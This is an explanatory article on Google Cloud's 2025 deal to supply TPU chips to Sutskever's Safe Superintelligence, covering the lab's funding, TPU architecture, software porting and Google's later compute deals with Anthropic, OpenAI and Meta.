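# Google Cloud's 2025 agreement to supply TPU chips to Safe Superintelligence

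## SSI and Google's chips before April 2025

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with two partners in June 2024. Its one stated goal is to build a safe AI system far more intelligent than people. In April 2025 Google Cloud, which rents out computers, announced that SSI would do its research on tensor processing units (TPUs), the machine-learning chips that Google designs. Later that week, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also invested in SSI. SSI's choice of chip was unusual because most AI labs at the time trained their models on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). It was also a little odd for Google to rent scarce hardware to another AI developer, since it has its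 own AI models.

### A lab with nothing to sell

Sutskever had left OpenAI a month before he announced the new company. In November 2023 he had joined the board members who tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and later said he regretted it. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, the three promised that their business model would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

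SSI planned to release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence to offer, Sutskever told Bloomberg in an interview quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The plan was meant to insulate the lab from the distraction of customers, but it also left SSI without revenue while it had to pay for compute (the capacity to train, run and experiment with models) from the start. A company with a popular chatbot can spend some of its subscription income on chips, whereas SSI had to pay for everything with its investors' money.

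In 2024, people could only guess how much money that might take. On the day of the announcement, Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* listed the figures then in circulation. Altman had said GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival lab Anthropic, expected models costing $1 billion that year and $10 billion the next, and common estimates for a cluster that could train a human-level system started at $100 billion. Nobody was likely to raise $100 billion without a product, so Transformer inferred that Sutskever expected better algorithms to lower the cost, perhaps to around $10 billion.

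Sutskever's remarks are consistent with that reading but don't confirm it. He had been an early advocate of scaling, the idea that models improve as developers give them more computing power. But in an interview that September, published by Reuters as *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), he complained that people who invoke scaling neglect to ask "what are we scaling?" He expected the formula to change but gave no details.

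SSI's executives told Reuters the same month that the company, which had ten employees, had raised its first large sum, $1 billion in cash, in a report that Business Day (2024) carried. The investors included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel, along with NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. Unnamed sources put SSI's valuation at $5 billion, but the company declined to give a figure. Gross said he wanted backers who would accept "a couple of years" of research before anything reached the market.

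SSI planned to spend the money on computing power and hiring, and Gross was in charge of both computing and fundraising. By Amodei's forecast, the billion dollars would have paid for one leading model of 2024, with nothing left for the salaries of SSI's ten people or for failed experiments. Business Day also reported that SSI meant to work with cloud providers and chip companies but had not yet decided which. SSI still had no revenue in February 2025, when it was raising a second, larger round, as Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. The price of compute largely determines how long a lab without revenue can continue its research.

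### How a TPU works

Nearly all the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but the matrices hold only 2n² numbers. When n is 256, that is about 16.8 million multiplications on 131,072 numbers, with each number used 256 times. A processor that fetches each number from memory every time it is used will spend much of its time and energy doing so.

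The TPU avoids most of that fetching. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers at its centre. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell, and keeps them there while the input numbers enter from the left and move across, one cell at a time. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to a running sum from the neighbouring cell, and passes on the new sum. The finished sums come out at the far edge, and no cell has to read from main memory along the way. Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array.

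The chip's published peak speed of about 92 trillion operations a second follows from the size of the grid. Each of its 65,536 cells does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second. The design trades flexibility for speed. Control circuits take up just 2% of the chip's area, and a TPU cannot run a word processor, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*.

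That first chip handled only inference, which means running an already trained model, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. Later generations do both. They multiply numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 (BF16) and add the products in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating in long sums.

One chip is far too small for a large model, so Google links chips into groups called pods. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, each chip connects directly to its four or six nearest neighbours. The connections at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, which halves the longest distance that data must travel. The number of cables per chip stays the same however large the pod grows, which makes big pods comparatively cheap to build, but data for a distant chip must pass through the chips in between. Customers can rent a whole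 pod or a part of one, called a slice.

Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, gives an idea of the scale. Google unveiled it in April 2025, and Google's *Ironwood* (2025) gives each chip a peak of 4,614 teraflops, or trillion arithmetic operations a second. A full pod has 9,216 chips. Multiplying the two gives about 42.5 million teraflops, which is 42.5 exaflops, for a power draw of nearly 10 megawatts. (Google billed Ironwood as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, which is a strange thing to say when the original TPU did nothing else.)

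The 42.5 exaflops apply to FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 2,307 teraflops per chip in BF16, half the FP8 figure, which comes to about 21.3 exaflops for the pod. Google's advertised comparison, that the pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer, is invalid because, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops are for 64-bit arithmetic, which demands much more of the hardware per operation. All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and real programs fall short of them.

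Ironwood was not yet on sale in April 2025. Google promised it for later that year, so SSI was presumably running an older chip at the time of the announcement. The largest pods in the older range had 8,960 v5p chips and peaked at about 4.1 exaflops in BF16, a fifth of the peak for an Ironwood pod. Vahdat introduced two successors to Ironwood in 2026 in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, one for training and one for inference.

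An ordinary processor has circuits that guess which data a program will need next and reorder its instructions as it runs. The TPU lacks these circuits, so Google's compiler, XLA, has to plan the movement of data in advance when it translates a model's computation into instructions for the chip. This makes the first run slow. Later runs are fast, but XLA may have to compile again if the length of the input text or the number of examples changes. A company that serves one finished model to millions of users can plan for this fairly easily. It is more of a nuisance for researchers, who often change what they run.

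### GPUs, CUDA and the work of switching

A GPU starts from a more general design. Google Cloud describes it as a processor with several thousand arithmetic units working at the same time, each of which must read its inputs from nearby memory and write its results back. This contrast was once fair, but it now overstates the TPU's advantage because Nvidia's modern chips also contain dedicated matrix units. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory, a description that could also fit a TPU.

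The remaining hardware differences are mostly in how the cores are controlled and how the chips are connected. A GPU has many small cores that can follow separate instructions, while a TPU has one or two large ones. Nvidia can also connect up to 256 H100 chips so that each can reach any other in a single hop. According to How To Scale Your Model, GPUs have simpler communication but a more complicated programming model.

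For a lab choosing between Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, the software probably matters more. Nvidia's GPUs run on CUDA, the company's own platform for parallel computing. Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. They use PyTorch, a free library of ready-made functions, and Nvidia's engineers have spent years making it run fast on CUDA. Google's developers have long used a different library, JAX, which relies on the XLA compiler. *Google Challenges Nvidia by Adjusting Its TPUs to Meta's PyTorch* (Reuters, 2025) concludes that most developers could not get Nvidia-like performance from TPUs without significant extra engineering.

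*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured how bad the mismatch was. It took about 60 functions from each of the main libraries, some chosen for popularity and the rest at random, and ran the libraries' own tests for them on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, against 8% on the GPU. Of those that worked on both, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took a sixth of a millisecond on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU. In JAX, by contrast, only 3% of functions failed on the TPU, and 92% ran faster there than on the GPU.

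I would not carry those slowdowns over to a real training run, some of which last for months.

The tests timed single small functions on hardware that was already several years old, whereas a long run repeats the same compiled program many times. The failures are harder to dismiss than the timings, because a program stops at the first function that does not work.

In April 2025 a lab with PyTorch code could move to TPUs either by rewriting the code in JAX or by keeping PyTorch and using an adapter called PyTorch/XLA. *TorchTPU* (2026), by Basile, Ko and colleagues, who built the adapter's successor at Google, explains that the adapter required every chip to run identical code. In ordinary PyTorch programs, one process often does a little extra work, such as keeping the logs. Developers had to find such differences and remove them.

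The model may also need changes. Many language models process text in blocks 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs work best at widths of 128 or 256, and a narrower block leaves part of the grid idle. The lab must rewrite any hand-written CUDA code for the TPU. Engineers must also reconsider how to divide the model among chips, because a division that suits Nvidia's any-to-any connections may be slow on TPUs, which pass data from neighbour to neighbour. The successor, TorchTPU, removes some of this work, but SemiAnalysis still described it as in private beta in 2026, so it came too late for SSI's decision.

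SSI probably faced a lower barrier to adopting TPUs than most companies. It was less than a year old, with little existing code to convert and no customers a rewrite could disrupt. But it had very few engineers, and porting would have taken them away from research. Starting in JAX would also have left SSI able to return to GPUs, since 98% of the JAX functions that Mince and colleagues tested passed on GPUs as well.

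### From Google's data centres to outside customers

Google developed its first TPU for its own services rather than for sale. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. Jouppi and colleagues recount that the team then designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and Google began using it in 2015.

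Google opened its TPUs to outsiders in stages. When it revealed the second generation in May 2017, it offered researchers free use of 1,000 boards, according to TOP500. Paid rental began in February 2018, in limited quantities, at $6.50 an hour per board. InfoQ (2018) compared this with $1.46 an hour for an Nvidia P100 GPU at the time, though the two differed so much in speed that hourly price alone is a poor measure of value. Google Cloud's *Google’s scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods* later announced that customers could use whole pods.

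Even then, Google kept most of its TPUs for its own use. The larger change came in 2022, when Google's cloud division won control of the group that sells TPUs and, Reuters reported, got a much larger allocation of chips to rent out. By the spring of 2025, Apple and Anthropic had both used TPUs to build large models. Reuters reported that April that Nvidia's GPUs still held more than 80% of the AI chip market.

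## The April 2025 announcement and Alphabet's reported stake

Google announced that SSI would use its TPUs on 9 April 2025, during Google Cloud Next, its cloud division's conference in Las Vegas. *Global startups are building the future of AI on Google Cloud* (Mowry, 2025) listed SSI fifteenth among 21 startups with "new or expanded work" on Google's cloud. In SSI's one-sentence entry, Mowry wrote that the company would use the chips to speed up its work on "a safe, superintelligent AI", which he described as research and development.

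That wording commits the two companies to very little. Mowry called SSI's arrangement "partnering", which could mean a multi-year contract or an ordinary customer account. He described the whole list as "new or expanded", so SSI may have just signed up or may have been renting TPUs for months. Udio, which generates music, was the only other company on the list that he described as a TPU user, and he wrote that it trained its models and served its customers on the chips. Magic, which builds models for programmers, was renting more of Google's GPUs for research and training. For SSI he mentioned only research and development, although that probably covers all the work at a lab with no product.

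Data Center Dynamics (2025) reported that SSI "has said" it would use TPUs, but the statement came from Google's blog. SSI did not reply when the news site TechCrunch asked about it.

### What Reuters added on 11 April

On a Friday in April 2025, Reuters reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had joined venture capital firms in backing SSI, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not establish the terms of either investment, and spokespeople for Alphabet, Nvidia and SSI declined to comment. The following Monday, MT Newswires' *Nvidia, Alphabet Invest in AI Startup Safe Superintelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia had again declined to comment and that Alphabet and SSI had not immediately responded.

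The same Reuters article has the only on-the-record remarks about the TPU sale apart from Google's post. Mowry, who ran Google's partnerships with startups, gave Reuters an interview that week. In Reuters' paraphrase, he described the sale of chips to SSI "in significant quantities" as an example of Google's continuing effort to sell to outside customers. The phrase came without a figure, and it is unclear whether the words were his or the reporters'. Reuters quoted him directly on AI labs in general: "With these foundational model builders, the gravity is increasing dramatically over to us." Mowry's job was to win such customers, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it does confirm that Google saw SSI as more than just one of 21 startups.

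Two anonymous sources told Reuters that SSI was so far "primarily" using TPUs rather than GPUs. Their account goes well beyond Google's announcement, because it means SSI was already using TPUs by the time Google named it as a customer. It also implies that SSI had some GPUs.

According to Data Center Dynamics, TechCrunch had its own source, who called Google Cloud SSI's primary computing provider. That alone would not show that SSI used TPUs, because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs. But it is consistent with the claim that SSI relied on TPUs, and a later article supports both. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, published in July 2026, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that SSI had until then relied mainly on TPUs. SSI's reliance on TPUs is now the best supported of the claims that anonymous sources made about the company that week.

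Unnamed sources in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation* called SSI the most significant outside customer for TPUs since Google began offering them commercially. If "significant" means large, this is hard to believe. Anthropic had already built large models on TPUs, and two sources told Reuters that it had not cut its spending on them. SSI had about 20 employees and had not yet shown anyone a model. The sources may have meant that Sutskever's name would impress other buyers, which is plausible but doesn't indicate how many chips SSI rented.

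### The terms nobody published

Neither company disclosed the price or length of the agreement. They also did not disclose the number of chips or their generation, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute SSI obtained. A thousand of the v5p chips that Google was renting out at the time would have had a peak of roughly 0.46 exaflops in BF16, and a full pod about nine times that. Either amount could count as a significant quantity for a lab of 20 people.

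Mowry did not name a chip generation for SSI or Udio, and in April 2025 there was no evidence that Google had promised SSI Ironwood, the TPU it unveiled at the same conference. Some readers may have concluded that SSI was getting Ironwood, but Data Center Dynamics, which gave the chip's specifications in the same article as the SSI news, did not connect the two. SSI may well have moved to Ironwood after it went on sale.

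The companies also did not say whether the deal was exclusive. If SSI was "primarily" using TPUs, it was presumably free to use other chips too, and Data Center Dynamics noted that it was not known whether SSI had other providers. The deal could still include a looser obligation, such as a minimum annual spend with Google. Large cloud customers often make such commitments in return for a discount, and they could keep most of a lab's work on one supplier's hardware without barring it from using others.

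Neither Google nor SSI mentioned any safety conditions. The word "safe" in Mowry's sentence describes what SSI hopes to build. A supplier of scarce chips could ask a lab to let outsiders test its models, to protect them against theft, or to give notice before an unusually large training run. It is unknown whether Google asked for any of these. Mowry's sentence appeared in a list of customers, where companies don't normally set out contract terms, so the absence of conditions there is weak evidence either way.

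### Who reported which figure

The press covered SSI's fundraising more than its chips, but relied almost entirely on anonymous sources. On 7 February 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* described a deal that would value the company at four times its valuation of the previous September. Ten days later, one person told Bloomberg that SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, and that Greenoaks Capital Partners, a San Francisco venture capital firm, was leading the round and planned to invest $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Startup Is Fundraising at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* (2025) appears to be the earliest source for Greenoaks' share.

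The Wall Street Journal next reported the figure of about $2 billion, in early March. According to Israel Hayom's (2025) account of that report, people familiar with the matter still put the valuation at $30 billion. On 11 April, the same day as Reuters' report, the Financial Times reported that SSI had completed the round, raising $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence reportedly valued at $32B* seems to reproduce the newspaper's text. It attributes the list of investors to "multiple people familiar" and names Greenoaks, again with $500 million, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. CTech added DST Global, which had also invested in September. Reuters cited its own sources for the $32 billion valuation and Greenoaks' role, and was the first to name Alphabet and Nvidia as investors.

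Later articles mixed these reports together. Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence* credits Reuters with Greenoaks' $500 million, which Reuters' April article did not mention. The size of the round is a more serious discrepancy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder’s Firm Value Jumps Sixfold After $6 Billion Funding Round* cites the Financial Times but gives $6 billion instead of $2 billion. That looks like a slip, perhaps a confusion with the sixfold rise in SSI's valuation. However, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies, for a total of more than $7 billion raised, about the sum of a $1 billion first round and a $6 billion second round. PitchBook may have repeated the same error or counted money that the newspapers missed. The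 $2 billion figure is better supported, since the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times both reported it, a month apart, from people who knew about the deal.

The $32 billion is the price investors paid per share multiplied by the number of shares, so it was not money SSI could spend. For chips and salaries, SSI had the $2 billion and whatever remained of the first billion.

Nobody reported how much Alphabet or Nvidia invested, but the other figures suggest an upper limit on Alphabet's stake. If Alphabet bought its shares in this round, and the round raised $2 billion, including $500 million from Greenoaks, then all the other investors together put in $1.5 billion, enough to buy about 4.7% of a company worth $32 billion. Alphabet would have shared that 4.7% with at least Nvidia, Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz, so its own stake must have been smaller.

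Alphabet could have bought its SSI shares separately from this round and on different terms. Reuters' source said that Alphabet and Nvidia had joined SSI's backers, and Reuters mentioned the Greenoaks round in a separate sentence. PYMNTS combined the two and placed both companies in the round, which is the natural reading of the Reuters report.

Alphabet probably invested in SSI, but the investment is much less certain than the TPU agreement, which Google announced itself. Many outlets have since reported the investment, but most were repeating Reuters, which had one source. Reuters is careful about such reports, and none of the three companies denied this one. By July 2026, SiliconANGLE was listing Alphabet among SSI's chief backers without any "reportedly". It also listed GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, without explaining whether this was a second stake or the same one. In a press release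 from NVIDIA (2026), SSI's description of itself says its investors "include" Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Alphabet's absence is only weak evidence that it did not invest, because the list may be incomplete and also omits Lightspeed.

### How an investment can return as cloud revenue

Reuters described the funding as a sign of renewed interest in strategic investments, in which a company buys shares partly for business reasons. For a cloud provider, the business reason to invest in an AI lab is usually that such labs spend heavily on computing.

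Suppose a cloud company pays $100 million for 2% of a lab that investors value at $5 billion. The lab spends $80 million of the money on renting the cloud company's chips and keeps $20 million for salaries. If the cloud company spends 60 cents on hardware, electricity and staff for every dollar it charges, serving the lab costs it $48 million. The cloud company has then paid out $148 million and received $80 million, so its stake has cost it $68 million rather than $100 million. It can also report $80 million in cloud revenue and record the shares as an asset, not an expense.

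The saving is real only if the lab would otherwise have gone to a competitor or bought less computing. If the lab had planned to rent those chips anyway, the cloud company would have earned the same $32 million margin without buying any shares. Outsiders can't tell whether the investment won the customer just from seeing that money went out and came back.

Cloud credits, which are vouchers for computing time, can replace cash. Suppose the cloud company in the example gives the lab $100 million in credits for the same 2%. The lab can't spend them on salaries or with a competing cloud company. The credits cost the cloud company at most $60 million, and less if some go unused, yet both sides can describe the deal as a $100 million investment. Companies can also link the two deals by contract. For instance, the lab might promise to buy a certain amount of computing, or the investor might promise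 the lab early access to new chips. Such links are one reason competition regulators have looked into cloud companies' stakes in AI labs.

Google gives credits to startups. In his post, Mowry announced that AI companies in Lightspeed's portfolio would get upwards of $150,000 in Google Cloud credits, on top of those that any qualifying startup could claim. Two days later the Financial Times named Lightspeed as an investor in SSI, so SSI may have qualified. But $150,000 is less than 0.01% of the $2 billion SSI had just raised, and Google's startup credits are a promotion, not a payment for shares. Mowry mentioned the startup programme in his entry for Autoscience, which builds AI agents for scientific research, and the Lightspeed partnership in his entry for the backup company Eon.io. He mentioned neither in his entry for SSI.

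### Were the two deals linked?

The two days separate Google's blog post from a Reuters story, so they are weak evidence of a link between the deals. Google timed its post for the conference, and Reuters published once it had a source. Neither side has said when it signed either deal, and the signings could be months apart, in either order. SSI had been in talks with investors since at least early February and, if Reuters' sources were right, was already doing most of its work on TPUs by April.

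Reuters connected Alphabet's stake in SSI with the TPU contract. It described "twin moves" by Alphabet's corporate and cloud divisions with high-profile labs, including SSI and Anthropic, as evidence of a changing hardware strategy. It also reported that cloud providers increasingly invest in startups that are major customers. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. This history makes a link between the stake and the contract more likely than the dates alone would, but the link was Reuters' interpretation, and it cited no source saying that one deal depended on the other.

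The same source said that Nvidia had also invested, at a time when SSI was mostly using a competitor's chips, and nobody reported an accompanying order for GPUs. Nvidia's investment therefore doesn't seem to have come with a promise to buy its hardware, which makes it less clear whether Alphabet's did. Nvidia may have been hoping for later orders. In July 2026 it announced a new investment and a supply of chips in the same press release, which Google and SSI had not done in 2025.

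SSI also didn't need Alphabet's money to pay Google. It had raised $1 billion in September 2024 and, based on reported figures, at least $500 million more from Greenoaks, a venture capital firm that doesn't sell chips. A lead investor normally negotiates the share price, so if Alphabet joined that round, it probably accepted terms that Greenoaks had already agreed. This counts against the idea that Google won SSI's business by investing at an inflated valuation. It doesn't rule out a side agreement on the price of computing or access to it.

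SSI had its own reasons to choose TPUs, including that it had little existing code to adapt. Sutskever's earlier career at Google is a weaker explanation than it seems, because he left for OpenAI in 2015, before Google had a TPU that could train models.

The prospect of a large customer may have mattered more than usual to Alphabet, because SSI gave investors little else to judge. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times' sources said that the company disclosed little about its work even to its backers. A venture capital firm investing on those terms is betting on Sutskever. Alphabet could make the same bet and also expect SSI to spend some of its money on Google Cloud, whether or not a contract required it. This would matter less if the shares belong to GV rather than Alphabet itself, since a venture arm that invests for financial return has less reason to care where a startup rents its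 computers.

A link between Alphabet's reported stake and the TPU agreement is plausible, but no published evidence shows one. A report that Alphabet had paid for its shares in cloud credits, or that SSI had promised investors it would spend a minimum amount with Google, would be the first direct evidence.

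## Google's sale of computing to rival AI labs, 2025 to 2026

When SSI became a TPU customer, Google was already supplying a much bigger competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Under a partnership formed in 2023, Anthropic trained models on Google's hardware and sold them to businesses through Google Cloud. DatacenterDynamics reported in 2025 that Google had invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic for a 14% stake and planned to add $750 million that September in convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares. Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights.

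If Reuters was right about Alphabet's investment, the SSI deal followed the same pattern, with Google selling computing to a company that it part-owned and that competed with its own AI lab, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Google and SSI published no terms. Anthropic had to publish many of its own when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its case shows much more about how these arrangements work.

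### Anthropic

In October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, worth "tens of billions of dollars", with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. The chip count is consistent with that capacity, since a million chips would fill about 108 Ironwood pods, which would draw a little over a gigawatt at nearly 10 megawatts each. Anthropic said it chose TPUs for their price, performance and efficiency, and because it already had experience training and running models on them.

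Anthropic (2026) announced a second expansion in April 2026, for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from 2027. The agreement also included Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. Anthropic attributed the size of the order to its growth, saying its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

Later that month Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) both attribute the terms to Anthropic, so this investment is much better sourced than Alphabet's stake in SSI. Only $10 billion was unconditional, in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and the other $30 billion depended on performance targets. Anthropic later filed the contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission,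 and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that these were revenue targets, with the numbers blacked out. By October, Google's remaining potential financing was $20 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic had presumably met enough targets by then to unlock $10 billion.

Much more money is due to flow the other way. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It has also agreed to lease $161.2 billion of TPU systems through Broadcom and estimates that it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds up these items,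 using a slightly lower figure for Google from an earlier version of the filing, and gets roughly $400 billion tied to TPUs. That total is generous, because the spending from 2028 to 2031 is only an estimate and Anthropic did not disclose how much of the Google Cloud minimum is for TPUs rather than other services. The firm commitments to Google and Broadcom come to about $280 billion.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Google's 13.4% stake was worth about $147 billion at the share price in Anthropic's public offering. Google had paid about $33 billion for the stake, including $10 billion for shares bought alongside the offering. Some of that money will return to Google as cloud revenue, but it could cover only about 27% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other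 investors.

### OpenAI and Meta

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just signed a surprise deal with Google* cited a June 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI had agreed in May to use Google Cloud, including its TPUs. OpenAI needed more capacity and had relied almost entirely on Microsoft's cloud since 2019. It soon confirmed to Reuters that it was testing some TPUs but said it had no plans to deploy them at scale, according to GuruFocus' *OpenAI Passes on Google's TPUs for Now*. Unnamed sources said that Google had supplied lower-tier versions and kept its most advanced chips for Gemini.

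That position seems to have changed. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips*, published in October 2026, cites one person familiar with the matter and gives no financial terms. Parekh overstated the report by writing that OpenAI itself "said" it would buy the chips. In November, 刘's *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, noted that nobody had officially confirmed the purchase. However, OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to make its frontier models run well on TPUs, and few companies would create that job for a small trial. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main data-centre suppliers, has announced that it will rent out TPUs from 2027, which would let OpenAI use them without renting directly from a competitor.

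Reuters' *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* (2026) cited a February report by The Information that Meta had signed a multi-year, multibillion-dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs for developing new models. Both companies declined to comment. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* added that Meta was considering buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027.

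By October 2026 TPUs were running AI models in production at Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, which drew on a post on Google's developer blog. Meta created PyTorch, which ran poorly on TPUs in Mince and colleagues' tests. Meta now serves models on TPUs through a PyTorch-based program that mostly spares developers from rewriting code, so a lab considering TPUs today faces a smaller software problem than SSI did in 2025. How many chips Meta uses and what it pays for them are still secret.

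### Labs that rent Nvidia chips from Google

A lab can be a large Google Cloud customer without using Google's chips. In June 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced a partnership with Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab founded by David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Ineffable will use one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs on Google's cloud. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also rents Nvidia GPUs through Google Cloud.

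Of these customers, Ineffable is the most like SSI, but it chose Nvidia chips on Google Cloud rather than TPUs. Its founder, David Silver, is a famous researcher who once worked at Google, its goal is superintelligence, and it raised $1.1 billion in its first round, slightly more than SSI did. These similarities made it a good candidate to follow SSI in adopting TPUs, if SSI's example were going to persuade anyone. Silver said his team had evaluated the market and found Google Cloud the best fit for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He also praised the way Google combines hardware and software.

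Other founders seem to be doing the same. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which leading researchers leave Google, raise billions from investors that include Google's venture arm, and spend the money on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Google still earns something on each contract, but it first has to buy the GPUs from Nvidia.

### How much did SSI matter?

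SSI had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year, so all of SSI's funds would have covered a little over two months of it. Analysts estimate that TPU systems cost about $26 billion to $35 billion a gigawatt, so $3 billion would have bought roughly a tenth of a gigawatt. SSI was renting, which spreads the cost, but the "significant quantities" in Reuters' interview with Mowry were almost certainly tiny next to Anthropic's order.

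There is little sign that SSI's example swayed the large buyers, although Sutskever's name may have helped Google's sales staff. Anthropic had been using Google's infrastructure for two years before the SSI announcement, and gave its own experience with TPUs as a reason for expanding its use of them. OpenAI went to Google because it was short of computing capacity, and at first declined to use TPUs on a large scale. Meta has not explained its choice. Neither Google nor any of these customers has publicly credited SSI's example, and SemiAnalysis attributes the growing demand to the chips' performance relative to their total cost.

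A customer of SSI's size now makes little difference to the business. Google says it has nearly 100 TPU customers (Rijo, 2026, *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers as it adds TPU 8tx*), and 刘 lists trading firms, retailers and universities among them, as well as AI labs. When SSI signed up, outsiders could normally get TPUs only by renting them from Google Cloud, but since April 2026 Google has also sold complete TPU systems to selected customers for their own data centres.

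### Why Google sells to competitors

Google's most obvious reason for selling computing to rival AI labs is revenue. Parekh reported that Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and that its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Alphabet said that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to the growth but did not say how much.

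Analysts expect those sales to grow quickly. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, forecast $84 billion of TPU system sales in 2027. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect $120 billion. Most of the gap comes from their price assumptions. Nowak expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts that year, which would bring in $112 billion at the $35 billion a gigawatt that Kan and colleagues use.

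Google also has reason to want a smaller role for Nvidia. It rents out both Nvidia's GPUs and its own TPUs, and the price it pays for each GPU includes Nvidia's profit margin. Selling more TPUs spreads the design cost over more chips and gives outside programmers a reason to improve the TPU software. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that Google Cloud executives had an internal goal of winning up to a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue, which was then about $200 billion. A tenth would be about $20 billion, and both forecasts for 2027 are far higher.

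Owning part of a competitor is also a hedge. If a business chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale, but its Anthropic shares may rise. Google may also collect rent on the chips that run Claude, and a fee if the customer buys through Google Cloud. Sales through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. SSI has no sales, so Google could gain from its success only through computing and Alphabet's reported shares.

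### The cost to Google DeepMind

DeepMind can't use the TPUs that Google sells to Anthropic. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents. They object mainly to the length of the contracts. They argue that Meta and SpaceX can take back the spare computing they sell when their own researchers need it, whereas Google has given up that option for years. In August 2026, they concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of catching up.

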